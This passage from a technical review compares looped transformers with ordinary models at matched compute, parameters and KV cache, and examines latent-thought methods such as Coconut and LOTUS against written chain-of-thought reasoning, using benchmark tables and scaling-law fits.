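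### More steps without more knowledge

Extra layers could provide both more computation steps and more storage, and small controlled experiments separate the two. These experiments usually compare a model that runs *k* layers *L* times with one that has *k* × *L* different layers. Saunshi and colleagues did this with symbolic problems and found that one layer run eight times matched eight separate layers.

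Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with nested arithmetic. Given "+ × 5 6 4", a model must output (5 × 6) + 4 modulo 23, which is 11, without writing any intermediate result. The table shows accuracy on expressions of three lengths, with a separate training run for each.

| Model | Layer applications | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
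| 2 layers, run six times | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 different layers | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping always beat running the same layers once. Three layers run four times also beat 12 different layers on the longest expressions, with a quarter of the weights. This is probably because the same few rules apply at every level of nesting, and a shared layer can learn them once instead of relearning them at each depth. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer model might catch up with longer training. Six layers run twice did no better than 12 different layers, so looping doesn't guarantee an advantage over separate layers.

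Path doubling also repeats one operation, so it suits a loop. Zhu and colleagues prove that a single looped layer can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network. The number of loops is proportional to the logarithm of the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of points. If that route has 1,000 steps, the logarithm is about 10. The proof assumes that vectors have more entries as the network grows and that attention covers later as well as earlier positions, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

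To measure storage, they trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters to memorise invented biographies containing details such as birth dates and employers. Both the ordinary models and those that ran four passes stored about two bits per parameter. Raschka describes a similar finding in *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which calls the depth gained by reusing layers "virtual logical depth". There, too, looping improved results on multi-step mathematics but barely changed the amount of memorised information. If two bits per parameter held for Nanbeige4.2-3B, its layers could store about 750 MB of facts however often they ran, while 44 different layers could store twice that.

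Before any fine-tuning, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B beat the company's earlier 3B model by seven points on GSM8K, 16 on MMLU-Pro and 17 on GPQA. The lab classes MMLU-Pro and GPQA as tests of knowledge, which a loop should barely help, although both also require reasoning. The new model also had more and better training data, which is a more likely source of much of the gain than the loop.

### What the repeated passes compute

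Applying a calculation repeatedly to its own result often leads to a value that the calculation no longer changes, called a fixed point. For example, starting from 0, the rule "halve the number and add 3" gives 3, then 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and it approaches 6. Six is a fixed point because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. Each repetition halves the remaining distance to 6, so the first eight cover 99.6% of the way from 0 and the next eight change the result very little.

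In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in four looped models. They ran 256 GSM8K questions through each one and measured how far the vectors after each loop were from those after 128 loops. The vectors settled quickly in Huginn, in a smaller model called Parcae and in a version of Llama converted to use a loop, but kept changing in Ouro.

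In a settled loop, each layer has its own fixed point, so different layers can still produce different vectors. If a four-layer loop returns exactly the vector it received, layer 1 receives the same input on the next pass and produces the same output, and so do layers 2, 3 and 4. The token's vector therefore goes through the same sequence of values on every pass. Blayney and colleagues also prove that each layer's attention pattern changes little between passes once the layer's input has nearly stopped changing. Further loops then gather the same information from the same tokens, which helps explain why they stop improving the answer.

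Before they settle, the passes seem to repeat the work of an ordinary transformer. An ordinary transformer's layers tend to first mix information between tokens, then build up a representation of the meaning, and finally refine the next-token prediction. In Ouro and Parcae, every pass goes through these stages again, and Ouro's later passes begin by partly undoing the previous pass's prediction. The converted Llama does the opening and closing work in its entry and exit layers and repeats only the middle stages. In Huginn, the vectors' usefulness for answering questions rose over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off.

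This looks more like successive revision than a chain of separate deductions. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looked for such a chain in Huginn's loops by decoding the intermediate vectors while the model did arithmetic without writing out its steps. It found little evidence of a chain, although its methods could have missed one. Huginn also scored considerably higher on GSM8K when it could write out its steps than when it had to rely on its loops.

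Some tokens' vectors don't settle as the layers repeat. Geiping and colleagues found some that circled in a regular orbit, including the vector for the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, and others that drifted steadily in one direction. They suggest that the drift could let the model count its loops. Blayney and colleagues found that such cases are rare.

A settled loop might also need less memory, because its later passes produce similar keys and values. In Huginn, new passes can overwrite the cache entries of old ones, and the score for conversation quality did not fall when the cache held only four passes. Ouro can also keep fewer entries while it writes, although its vectors do not settle. Keeping only the last pass's entries cut the cache to a quarter and left GSM8K at 78.9%, while MATH500 fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first pass's entries lowered GSM8K to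 18.7%. While the model reads a prompt, however, all four passes need their own entries, and sharing them lowered GSM8K by more than ten points. The memory needed for a long prompt therefore still grows in proportion to the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes.

### Running more loops than in training

Running a looped model for more passes at test time can fail to make it more capable, as Ouro shows. Zhu and colleagues trained the 2.6B model with four passes for most of pretraining, after an attempt with eight made training unstable. They then ran it with up to eight. The table gives percentages for the base model on MMLU and for the reasoning-trained version on the other two tests.

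| Passes | MMLU | Olympiad problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Between four and eight passes, the MMLU score fell by only two points, but the score on the olympiad problems almost halved. Slight damage at each token probably adds up over a long written solution, as when researchers remove a layer.

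Zhu and colleagues suggest that Ouro approaches a fixed point after its fourth pass, because consecutive passes from the fourth onwards gave almost identical answers on a yes-or-no test. Blayney and colleagues measured the vectors directly and found that they never settled. Both observations can be correct, since a vector can change a lot without changing the answer.

Whether a loop settles depends largely on its design. Blayney and colleagues describe the update of a simple loop as

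new vector = A × old vector + B × input + other terms

The matrix A determines how much of the old vector survives each pass, like the "halve" in the number example. Its spectral radius ρ is the long-run factor by which repeated multiplication by A stretches or shrinks a vector. If ρ is below 1, the influence of the starting point fades. If ρ is 1, everything accumulates, as when "keep the number and add 3" gives 3, 6, 9 and so on without limit. A loop that receives its input only once has a ρ of 1. Feeding the input back in on every pass tends to bring ρ below 1, and in the converted Llama ρ was about 0.5.

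They tested this by training small models of 140 million parameters that differed only in ρ. Training used eight loops on average and at most 16. With ρ at 0.25, the model predicted text about as well at loop counts beyond those in training. With ρ at 1, the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse. These results were consistent with tests on untrained networks, none of which was stable unless it received the input on every pass. Networks with Ouro's style of normalisation were unstable even then.

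Huginn receives its input on every pass, and its vectors settle to nearly constant values. When it runs for more passes than usual, its scores stay the same or improve slightly. But once a looped model's vectors have settled, another 100 passes return almost the same result, even if the model has not solved the problem. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

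## Loops compared with layers at equal cost

Looping saves memory for weights, but running all the layers *N* times takes about *N* times as much computation per token, both in training and at test time. In *LoopMTP* (2026), three loops take about 2.5 times the computation of the same model without a loop, and nine loops about seven times. Beating an ordinary model with the same number of parameters is therefore weak evidence for looping, because the developer could have used the extra computation for a larger ordinary model.

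Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn, with 3.5 billion and 32 loops, with one of 112 billion. The figure for Huginn is too high, because training it took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter model, but even that model is nine times Huginn's size.

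### Which costs to match

Computation is only one of the costs. The table shows how running the middle half of a model's layers twice affects four of them.

| Budget | What it limits | Effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per token | Cost of training and of every answer | Up by about half |
| Stored parameters | How much the model can know | Unchanged |
| KV cache | Length of text the model can handle | Up by about half |
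| Training time on real chips | What the developer pays | Depends on how well the work suits the chips |

A dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, can't match the first three budgets at once. To use the same amount of computation, a looped version has to be narrower or have fewer layers, so it stores fewer parameters. A mixture of experts can avoid this, because adding experts that most tokens don't use increases storage with hardly any extra computation.

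*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, shows how a looped model can be matched to an ordinary one. The ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs its middle six layers twice, so it executes 18 layers in total. Narrowing its vectors to 1,056 numbers brings computation per token back to within 3% of the ordinary model's. This also shrinks every expert, so the looped version gets 288 experts per layer to bring the total back to about 3.9 billion parameters. Smaller keys and values keep the KV cache within 4% of the ordinary model's.

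### How much a repeated layer is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a loop in dense models. All their designs had an executed depth of 20, with two layers at each end that ran once. The 16 layer applications in between came from 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. They trained 116 models at six levels of total computation and fitted one formula to all of them:

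loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^−α + B × D^−β

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec the number in the repeated layers, *r* the loop count and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor that no model gets below, and the other letters are fitted constants. The recurrence-equivalence exponent, φ, measures how much repeating layers helps. If φ were 1, running a layer four times would be as good as having four different layers, and if it were 0, the three extra runs would add nothing.

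The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A layer run four times therefore counts as 4^0.46, or about 1.9 layers. The table applies this to the tested designs, and its last column gives the measured gap from the ordinary model at equal training computation, with each design at its best size.

| Loop count | Stored layers | Layers it is worth | Layers it pays for | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
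| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 15.0 | 20 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 20 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 20 | 0.09–0.12 |

A four-loop model with 410 million parameters, or about 51 million per stored layer, performs like an ordinary model with 11.6 layers and about 590 million parameters (Schwethelm and colleagues put it at 580 million). However, it takes as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion parameters. The gap did not close with scale. When they trained a pair of models with about 20 times the computation of their largest earlier runs, the four-loop model still trailed by 0.061.

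The exponent φ depends on the design and the training method. Many looped models save computation by backpropagating through only the later loops. This lowered the loss, because the saved computation allowed training on more text, but φ fell to 0.38, so each loop contributed less. Connecting the loops with hyper-connections, the parallel streams described earlier, raised φ to 0.65. Two loops then matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets, although the ordinary model might also have improved with hyper-connections.

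Two other comparisons suggest that a single extra loop has a smaller penalty than these figures imply. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models with two fully trained loops came within 0.008 of the loss of ordinary models at equal training computation, with 27–32% fewer parameters. With 8% more computation, one of them reached a loss 0.007 lower than the ordinary model's. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that distinct layers generally give better quality for the same training computation if the developer can store them. At some model sizes, however, a second loop was a better use of computation than more training text.

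All these results concern average loss on ordinary text, which can hide changes in reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated their fit on separate types of task. Loops were worth more on tests of knowledge and reading comprehension than on average text, though still less than real layers. The researchers found no consistent difference between the designs on maths word problems and leave the effect on reasoning open.

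### Loopie and the case for stopping at two

Loopie is a pair of mixture-of-experts models from IQuest Research, the larger of which stores 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. Loopie repeats each layer in place, so a three-layer model would run its layers in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B repeat the whole stack.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for repeating each layer in place. First, the layer receives similar input on both passes. In a 48-layer model that loops as a whole, layer 3 runs at depths 3 and 51, where the residual stream holds very different things. Repeated in place, it runs at depths 5 and 6. Second, in-place repetition suits large training systems, in which each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its results to the next group. Looping the whole stack sends the results back to the first group, while repeating a layer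 in place keeps the computation within one group. In a test on the smaller Loopie, in-place repetition started slightly behind whole-stack looping and overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

They matched Loopie to an ordinary model by training time instead of counted arithmetic. The ordinary model had 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. A version with 24 layers, each run twice, does the same arithmetic but needs about half as much memory for the intermediate results that training stores. The free memory let each chip process twice as many sequences at once, which used the chips more efficiently. Gao and colleagues spent the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Its nominal work, relative to the ordinary model, is

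(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

Each of Loopie's training steps took about as long as the ordinary model's. During training on 800 billion tokens, Loopie's average score on eight multiple-choice tests was lower at first, but it passed the ordinary model's at about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. Smaller looped models also beat their ordinary counterparts at all four sizes tested.

The result matters to a developer whose chips would otherwise run below capacity. It is weaker evidence that looping uses arithmetic more efficiently, since Loopie did 42% more of it. Processing more sequences at once applies only to training, so Loopie presumably still does extra arithmetic when it answers questions. Also, none of the eight tests requires long calculation.

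To choose the loop count, Gao and colleagues compared models with more loops against models with correspondingly more stored layers, training each on 250 billion tokens. More loops usually helped at a fixed parameter count, but the second run of each layer brought the largest gain, and the gains then shrank quickly. Every further loop uses computation that could go to width, layers or training text. They accept that higher loop counts may make sense where running the model takes little computation, or where it can adjust how many times it loops.

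### SMELT and the second visit

*SMELT* reached the same loop count under stricter matching. Its design runs the first and last quarters of the layers once and the middle half twice. In a small test model, looping the middle half gave a lower loss than looping any smaller or larger share. The paper then varied the loop count while holding computation, parameters and KV cache size constant.

| Loops through the middle half | Executed depth | Loss | DCLM Core (22 tests) |
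|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 | 27.3 |

Three or four loops still beat none, but each extra loop in this comparison requires narrower vectors. The researchers trained each version once, so the small difference between three and four loops may be due to chance.

They then trained matched pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion stored parameters, and fitted a separate curve for each design. The next table shows the share of training computation that SMELT saves in reaching the same loss as an ordinary model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The columns differ in the share of parameters that are inactive for each token.

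| Training computation (operations) | 85% inactive | 95% inactive | 97% inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10.0% (1–22) | 7.8% (3–15) | 6.8% (4–14) |
| 10²¹ | 18.0% (8–28) | 15.8% (10–25) | 14.7% (8–25) |
| 10²² (extrapolated) | 23.5% (8–42) | 20.9% (0–48) | 19.6% (0–51) |

Savings within the tested range were 6.8% to 18.0% and grew with scale. By type of text, they were highest on computer code, at about 20%, compared with 15% on web text. Benchmark scores also improved somewhat more than the fall in loss would predict, by an average of 1.3 points on MMLU. At the largest size, this excess was 1.9 points on symbolic problems and only 0.1 on world knowledge, as one would expect if looping adds steps but not facts.

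To see what the second visit does, the researchers compared the two runs of each layer. Attention matches a query from the current token against a key from each earlier token, then reads the values of the tokens that match. Queries and keys were almost the same on both visits, with a similarity of 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. Values changed more, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.74. So attention selects much the same tokens on both visits but reads different content from them on the second, because their vectors have already been through the looped layers once.

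The second visit also puts less attention on uninformative text. Transformers tend to put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern known as the attention sink. In a bracket-matching task whose prompt contains solved examples, one attention unit that matters for the task gave 60% of its attention to the opening token and 24% to the example answers on the first visit. On the second visit, the shares were 2% and 85%. These figures come from one unit on one task, although the sink also shrank more broadly. The additions to the residual stream pointed in similar directions on both visits and were larger on the second, so the second visit mostly strengthens what the first began. This fits the successive revision that researchers found in Huginn and Ouro.

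In *LatentLoop*, a separate team (He, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of loop by training models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters with all budgets matched to within 1%. They found that the first visit can use much less computation than the second. Their design averages neighbouring tokens in pairs for the first visit, which halves the length of the text, and uses the saved computation for wider vectors. At the same loss, it needs 19.0% less training computation than an ordinary model and 7.9% less than a SMELT-style loop. These figures imply that the SMELT-style loop needs about 12% less than the ordinary model, in the middle of the range that *SMELT* reports.

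### Studies that favour more loops

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, keep the number of parameters fixed and recommend increasing the loop count and the training text together as training computation grows. Each extra loop improves the model less than the one before. A 140-million-parameter model scored 7.5 on DCLM Core with one loop, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight. At 1.3 billion parameters, their looped model beat an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, by 3.0 points, and reached up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice as large.

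These comparisons match parameter counts, not computation. The looped models repeat their middle third, so one with eight loops does 2/3 + 8/3 ≈ 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token as its ordinary counterpart. A model twice the size does about twice as much. The result is useful for a phone that can't hold the larger model, but in a data centre that can, the larger model gives better quality with less arithmetic.

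Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replace the r^0.46 rule with a gain that has a ceiling:

effective parameters = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

Here N is the number of active parameters, N_loop the number in the repeated layers and R the loop count. The constant κ₁ sets the most that looping can add, and κ₂ sets how many loops it takes to get close to that limit. Both kinds of rule were fitted to dense models with up to eight loops, then used to predict the loss at held-out loop counts up to 16. The typical error was 0.009 for the rule with a ceiling and 0.031 for the power law, which overestimates the gain from looping at high loop counts. Both constants rise as a model stores more experts, so the gain levels off later and at a higher value in a mixture of experts than in a dense model.

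They also trained a looped model and an ordinary model with about twice as many parameters, using the same total computation for each. The looped model was trained on about three trillion tokens and the ordinary one on about six trillion. The table shows the results with different loop counts at test time, along with the computation needed to run the model relative to the ordinary one.

| Model | Loops | Running cost | Average of 14 tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
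|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion active | – | 1.0 | 50.2 | 42.9 | 39.8 |
| Looped, 0.3 billion active | 1 | 0.4 | 36.6 | 10.5 | 18.2 |
| | 2 | 0.8 | 43.0 | 30.0 | 24.1 |
| | 3 | 1.1 | 46.0 | 41.0 | 25.6 |
| | 4 | 1.5 | 46.7 | 41.5 | 27.1 |
| | 5 | 1.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 27.0 |

The rise from 36.6 to 46.9 overstates the gain from looping. Every looped row is the same model, trained to compute in several passes, so the 36.6 comes from stopping it after one pass and is lower than a good model without loops would score. The ordinary model scored higher than the looped one at every loop count. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard together, the two were about level once the looped model ran four or five times, which took 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute. On factual recall, the ordinary model was far ahead.

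The strongest evidence for higher loop counts comes from *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives two reasons why simple loops in a mixture of experts stop helping. The residual stream grows with every pass, as it does in very deep ordinary models, until training collapses. The router also tends to send a token to the same experts on every pass, so later passes repeat earlier work. The paper's design, LOOM, shrinks each addition to the stream, feeds the original token vector back in on every loop and carries earlier attention results forward. Each loop also has its own router, so different passes can use different experts.

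The comparison keeps computation nearly equal by letting each token use fewer experts as the loop count rises. Attention counts as 6 units of computation per layer and each active expert as 3, so *H* loops with *k* experts use H × (6 + 3k) units. One loop with 26 experts uses 84 units, and five loops with four experts use 90. All versions store 700 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens.

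| Loops | Executed depth | Experts per token | Relative cost | Perplexity | Average accuracy (7 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 10 | 26 | 84 | 18.36 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 84 | 17.37 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 84 | 16.58 | 39.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 90 | 16.54 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 60 | 3 | 90 | 16.57 | 39.5% |

The fall in perplexity equals a fall of about 0.10 in loss, several times the 0.02 that *SMELT* reports for its small test model. But the matched comparison includes only one ordinary model, a shallow one with ten layers and a third of its 80 experts active on every token. A deeper ordinary model with fewer active experts might have narrowed the gap. The looped model also needs a larger KV cache. Attention runs on every pass, so five loops need about five times as many entries. Accuracy on the seven commonsense tests rose by only 0.7 points, despite the large fall in perplexity.

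In tests by He and colleagues with no limit on computation, a 1.7-billion-parameter LOOM model did best with nine loops. Its perplexity was 7.77, against 9.62 for the ordinary version, and its average accuracy was 47.7%, against 42.4%.

### Why the best loop count differs

| Study | Type of model | What it holds equal | Best loop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Dense | Computation, KV cache | 1 |
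| Gao and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Training time | 2 |
| *SMELT* | Mixture of experts | Computation, parameters, KV cache | 2 |
| He and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Computation (within 7%), parameters | About 5 |
| Prairie and colleagues | Dense | Parameters | Rises with training computation |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed (third column). A study that fixes only the parameters lets the looped model use more computation, so adding loops helps until the gains run out. When a study fixes computation, each added loop leaves less for width, layers or training text. In dense models, fixing computation also leaves the looped model with fewer stored parameters, which may explain part of the penalty that Schwethelm and colleagues measured.

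The type of model also matters, because a dense model reuses exactly the same weights in each loop, while a mixture of experts lets the router choose again on each pass. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Loop MoE* that a token reached 16 distinct experts without looping and 36 with eight passes. Returns from extra passes also diminished more slowly when the router had more experts to choose from. In a four-layer loop, going from four passes to eight cut the loss by 0.032 with eight experts per layer and by 0.041 with 16.

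Plain and stabilised loops behave very differently beyond two or three passes. When He and colleagues looped an unmodified small model six times, training broke down and perplexity passed 1,300. Findings that two passes work best may therefore partly reflect designs that handle deeper loops badly. Nobody has yet repeated the five-loop result with the KV cache held equal and training runs as long as those in *SMELT*.

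### Adding a loop to a finished model

A developer might also add a loop to an existing model to produce a new release quickly. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested this at Microsoft on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base models. While training the models further to write out reasoning, they ran about a quarter of the layers twice, which increased the computation per token by 25–29%. They also trained an unlooped version of each model on the same data in the same order.

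After a short round of this training, the loop raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 44.2% to 48.3%. The larger models' scores barely changed, going from 82.7% to 82.3% at 4 billion parameters and from 86.5% to 85.9% at 9 billion. A longer round of training, also tested on harder benchmarks, had similar results. The harder benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement, since the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4B model on them.

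Small models often fail because their reasoning reaches the length limit. A rule that stops the reasoning shortly before the limit and forces an answer raised the unlooped 0.8B model from 44% to 54%, more than the loop achieved. When both models used the rule, the looped one still led by 57.3% to 54.8% at equal inference compute. These experiments don't rule out gains from a longer conversion, because they used at most 5.2 billion training tokens, while the successful conversions that Sukthanker and Cameron list used tens of billions.

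### Whether such savings could cause a step change

Saving 18% of training computation is equivalent to having 1.22 times as much. In the *SMELT* fit for ordinary models, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.237. A factor of 1.22 therefore cuts that part by about 5%, while ten times the computation cuts it by about 42%. This saving is a modest improvement in average loss, within the normal trend.

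Loops could still matter more for reasoning than for average loss, because they change how many steps a model can take. With the same amount of computation, SMELT raises executed depth by half and LOOM raises it fivefold. That could take a model past the minimum depth a task requires, as in the addition experiments. But in the largest comparison at equal training computation, by Chen and colleagues, the looped model only matched the non-looped model on reasoning and did worse on knowledge. None of the matched studies found a sudden rise in reasoning scores.

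A large jump is more plausible if a company keeps the parameter count and pays for several times more computation, as in the nine-loop LOOM model. Most of the improvement would then come from the extra computation, and the company could have spent the same amount on a larger model. Large developers also have less need to save memory by looping. For a fixed training budget, the best choice under the law fitted by Chen and colleagues is two loops when the weights must fit in 3 GB and no looping when they can take 10 GB.

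The main uncertainty is whether the savings hold at larger scale. *SMELT*'s measured savings grew as the training budget rose from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, but at 10²² the intervals already range from zero to about half. *SMELT* notes that forecasting the savings at a budget like 10²⁵ would require training runs of that size.

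## Reasoning carried forward as hidden states instead of words

A looped transformer repeats its layers before it produces a token, so each stretch of hidden computation still ends in a written token. Other designs feed the vector that the last layer produced at one position into the first layer at the next, without choosing a word in between. This lets hidden reasoning continue for as many steps as the developer allows.

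### Coconut's continuous thoughts

The best-known design of this kind is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), from researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where the final hidden state at one position becomes the entire input at the next. After a set number of these continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back to writing words.

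Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts for a model to copy, so *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) starts from written solutions and replaces their steps in stages. For a problem solved by 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30, 30 ÷ 5 = 6, with two thoughts for each step, the first stage replaces 3 × 12 = 36 with two continuous thoughts, the second replaces 36 − 6 = 30 with two more, and the third does the same for 30 ÷ 5 = 6.

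- At the start, the model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
- In stage one, two thoughts replace "3 × 12 = 36", and the model writes the other two steps and the answer.
- In stage two, four thoughts replace the first two steps.
- In stage three, six thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

The training loss covered only the text after the latent thoughts, so each thought was trained to help the model predict that text, not to encode the reasoning step it replaced. Training is slow because *n* thoughts need *n* + 1 forward passes, run one after another.

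Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used GSM8K and ProsQA, a puzzle set they created. Each ProsQA puzzle contains invented facts such as "Every dax is a wug", many of which don't help reach the answer, and the model must pick which of two categories something belongs to. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
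|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with a learned filler token in place of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored twice as high as the answers-only model. It was nine points less accurate than written reasoning but generated about eight tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA, it was about 20 points more accurate than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this advantage to a kind of breadth-first search, in which one vector holds several possible next steps and later thoughts eliminate the bad ones. To look for this search, they made the model continue in words after one or two thoughts. In one puzzle, the likeliest concept after one thought had a probability of 0.33. After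 two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch.

Among the controls in the table, a model that went through the same training stages without any thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, which suggests that nearly all the gain there came from the training schedule. The thoughts themselves added much only on GSM8K, about 10 to 12 points.

### Whether the thoughts do the reasoning

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) deleted the latent thoughts from trained models. This barely affected Coconut on ProsQA (98.0% to 97.8%) but cut its GSM8K score from 35.7% to 7.7%. The GSM8K drop probably overstates what the thoughts contribute, because Coconut had been trained to use them. Without them, it scored lower than Hao and colleagues' answers-only model, which reached 16.5%.

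Aswal and colleagues also found the search pattern in a model that used the filler token and never fed its final vector back, so the pattern can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search.

ProsQA does not require a chain of thoughts, at least for a pretrained model. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained Coconut versions of four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one point. The final answer was already the top candidate at the first thought. In a model with written reasoning, the intermediate concepts ranked first until the last step, when the answer replaced them. The Coconut models apparently found the answer in a single forward pass and then copied it from one thought to the next.

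Small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA did depend on their latent thoughts. Without them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 96.2% to 16.0% in a four-layer model, but only to 53.0% in an eight-layer model and 34.1% in a 12-layer model. This roughly fits the idea that extra hidden steps matter most when a model has too few layers to solve the problem in one pass.

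The clearest positive result comes from a harder search task in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), where models had to decide whether one point in a network could be reached from another. When training moved gradually from easy to hard cases, a model with hidden thoughts scored 99.9%, while a model without them scored 49.0%, no better than guessing. The method needed no written steps to imitate, but without the gradual training it scored 47.8%.

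The evidence from larger models is less favourable to Coconut. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Do Latent Tokens Think?*, 2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped the latent thoughts between unrelated MMLU questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning instead, it fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. The latent thoughts evidently carried little that the model needed. However, many MMLU questions test knowledge rather than long calculation, and a written solution to the wrong question may mislead a model into repeating its conclusion.

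Adding more thoughts has not helped either. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from six to 21, while its speed fell from 3.1 times that of written reasoning to 1.4 times. If the thoughts formed a chain of useful steps, Coconut should have solved some problems with 21 thoughts that it could not solve with six.

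### Closing the gap with written reasoning

Several methods improved on Coconut. CODI trains the hidden thoughts to match the internal state of a model that writes its reasoning, and SIM-CoT adds a second model that learns to turn each thought back into a written step. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compares these methods with written reasoning at three model sizes. LOTUS, in the last column, is the paper's own method, and all figures are GSM8K scores.

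| Model | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

The earlier methods matched written reasoning only in the smallest model, and at 3 billion parameters they trailed it by more than nine points. Fan and colleagues suggest that hidden thoughts drift away from meaningful computation because, unlike written tokens, they have no direct training target. The earlier methods also produce thoughts one after another, which loses part of hidden reasoning's speed advantage.

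LOTUS combines hidden thoughts with a loop. It places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of the written solution. The model processes all 150 positions at once and does this six times, each time adding the previous result to the original blank vectors. During training, the vector at each position after the last pass must predict the matching token of the written solution, so the third position of block two must predict the third token of step two. At test time, the model writes the answer directly from these vectors without turning them into words.

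In the 3B model, LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written reasoning on GSM8K and averaged slightly higher on three related tests (63.9% to 62.1%). Its thinking phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the solutions were full sentences instead of bare equations, both methods scored about 68%, and LOTUS was 6.9 times as fast.

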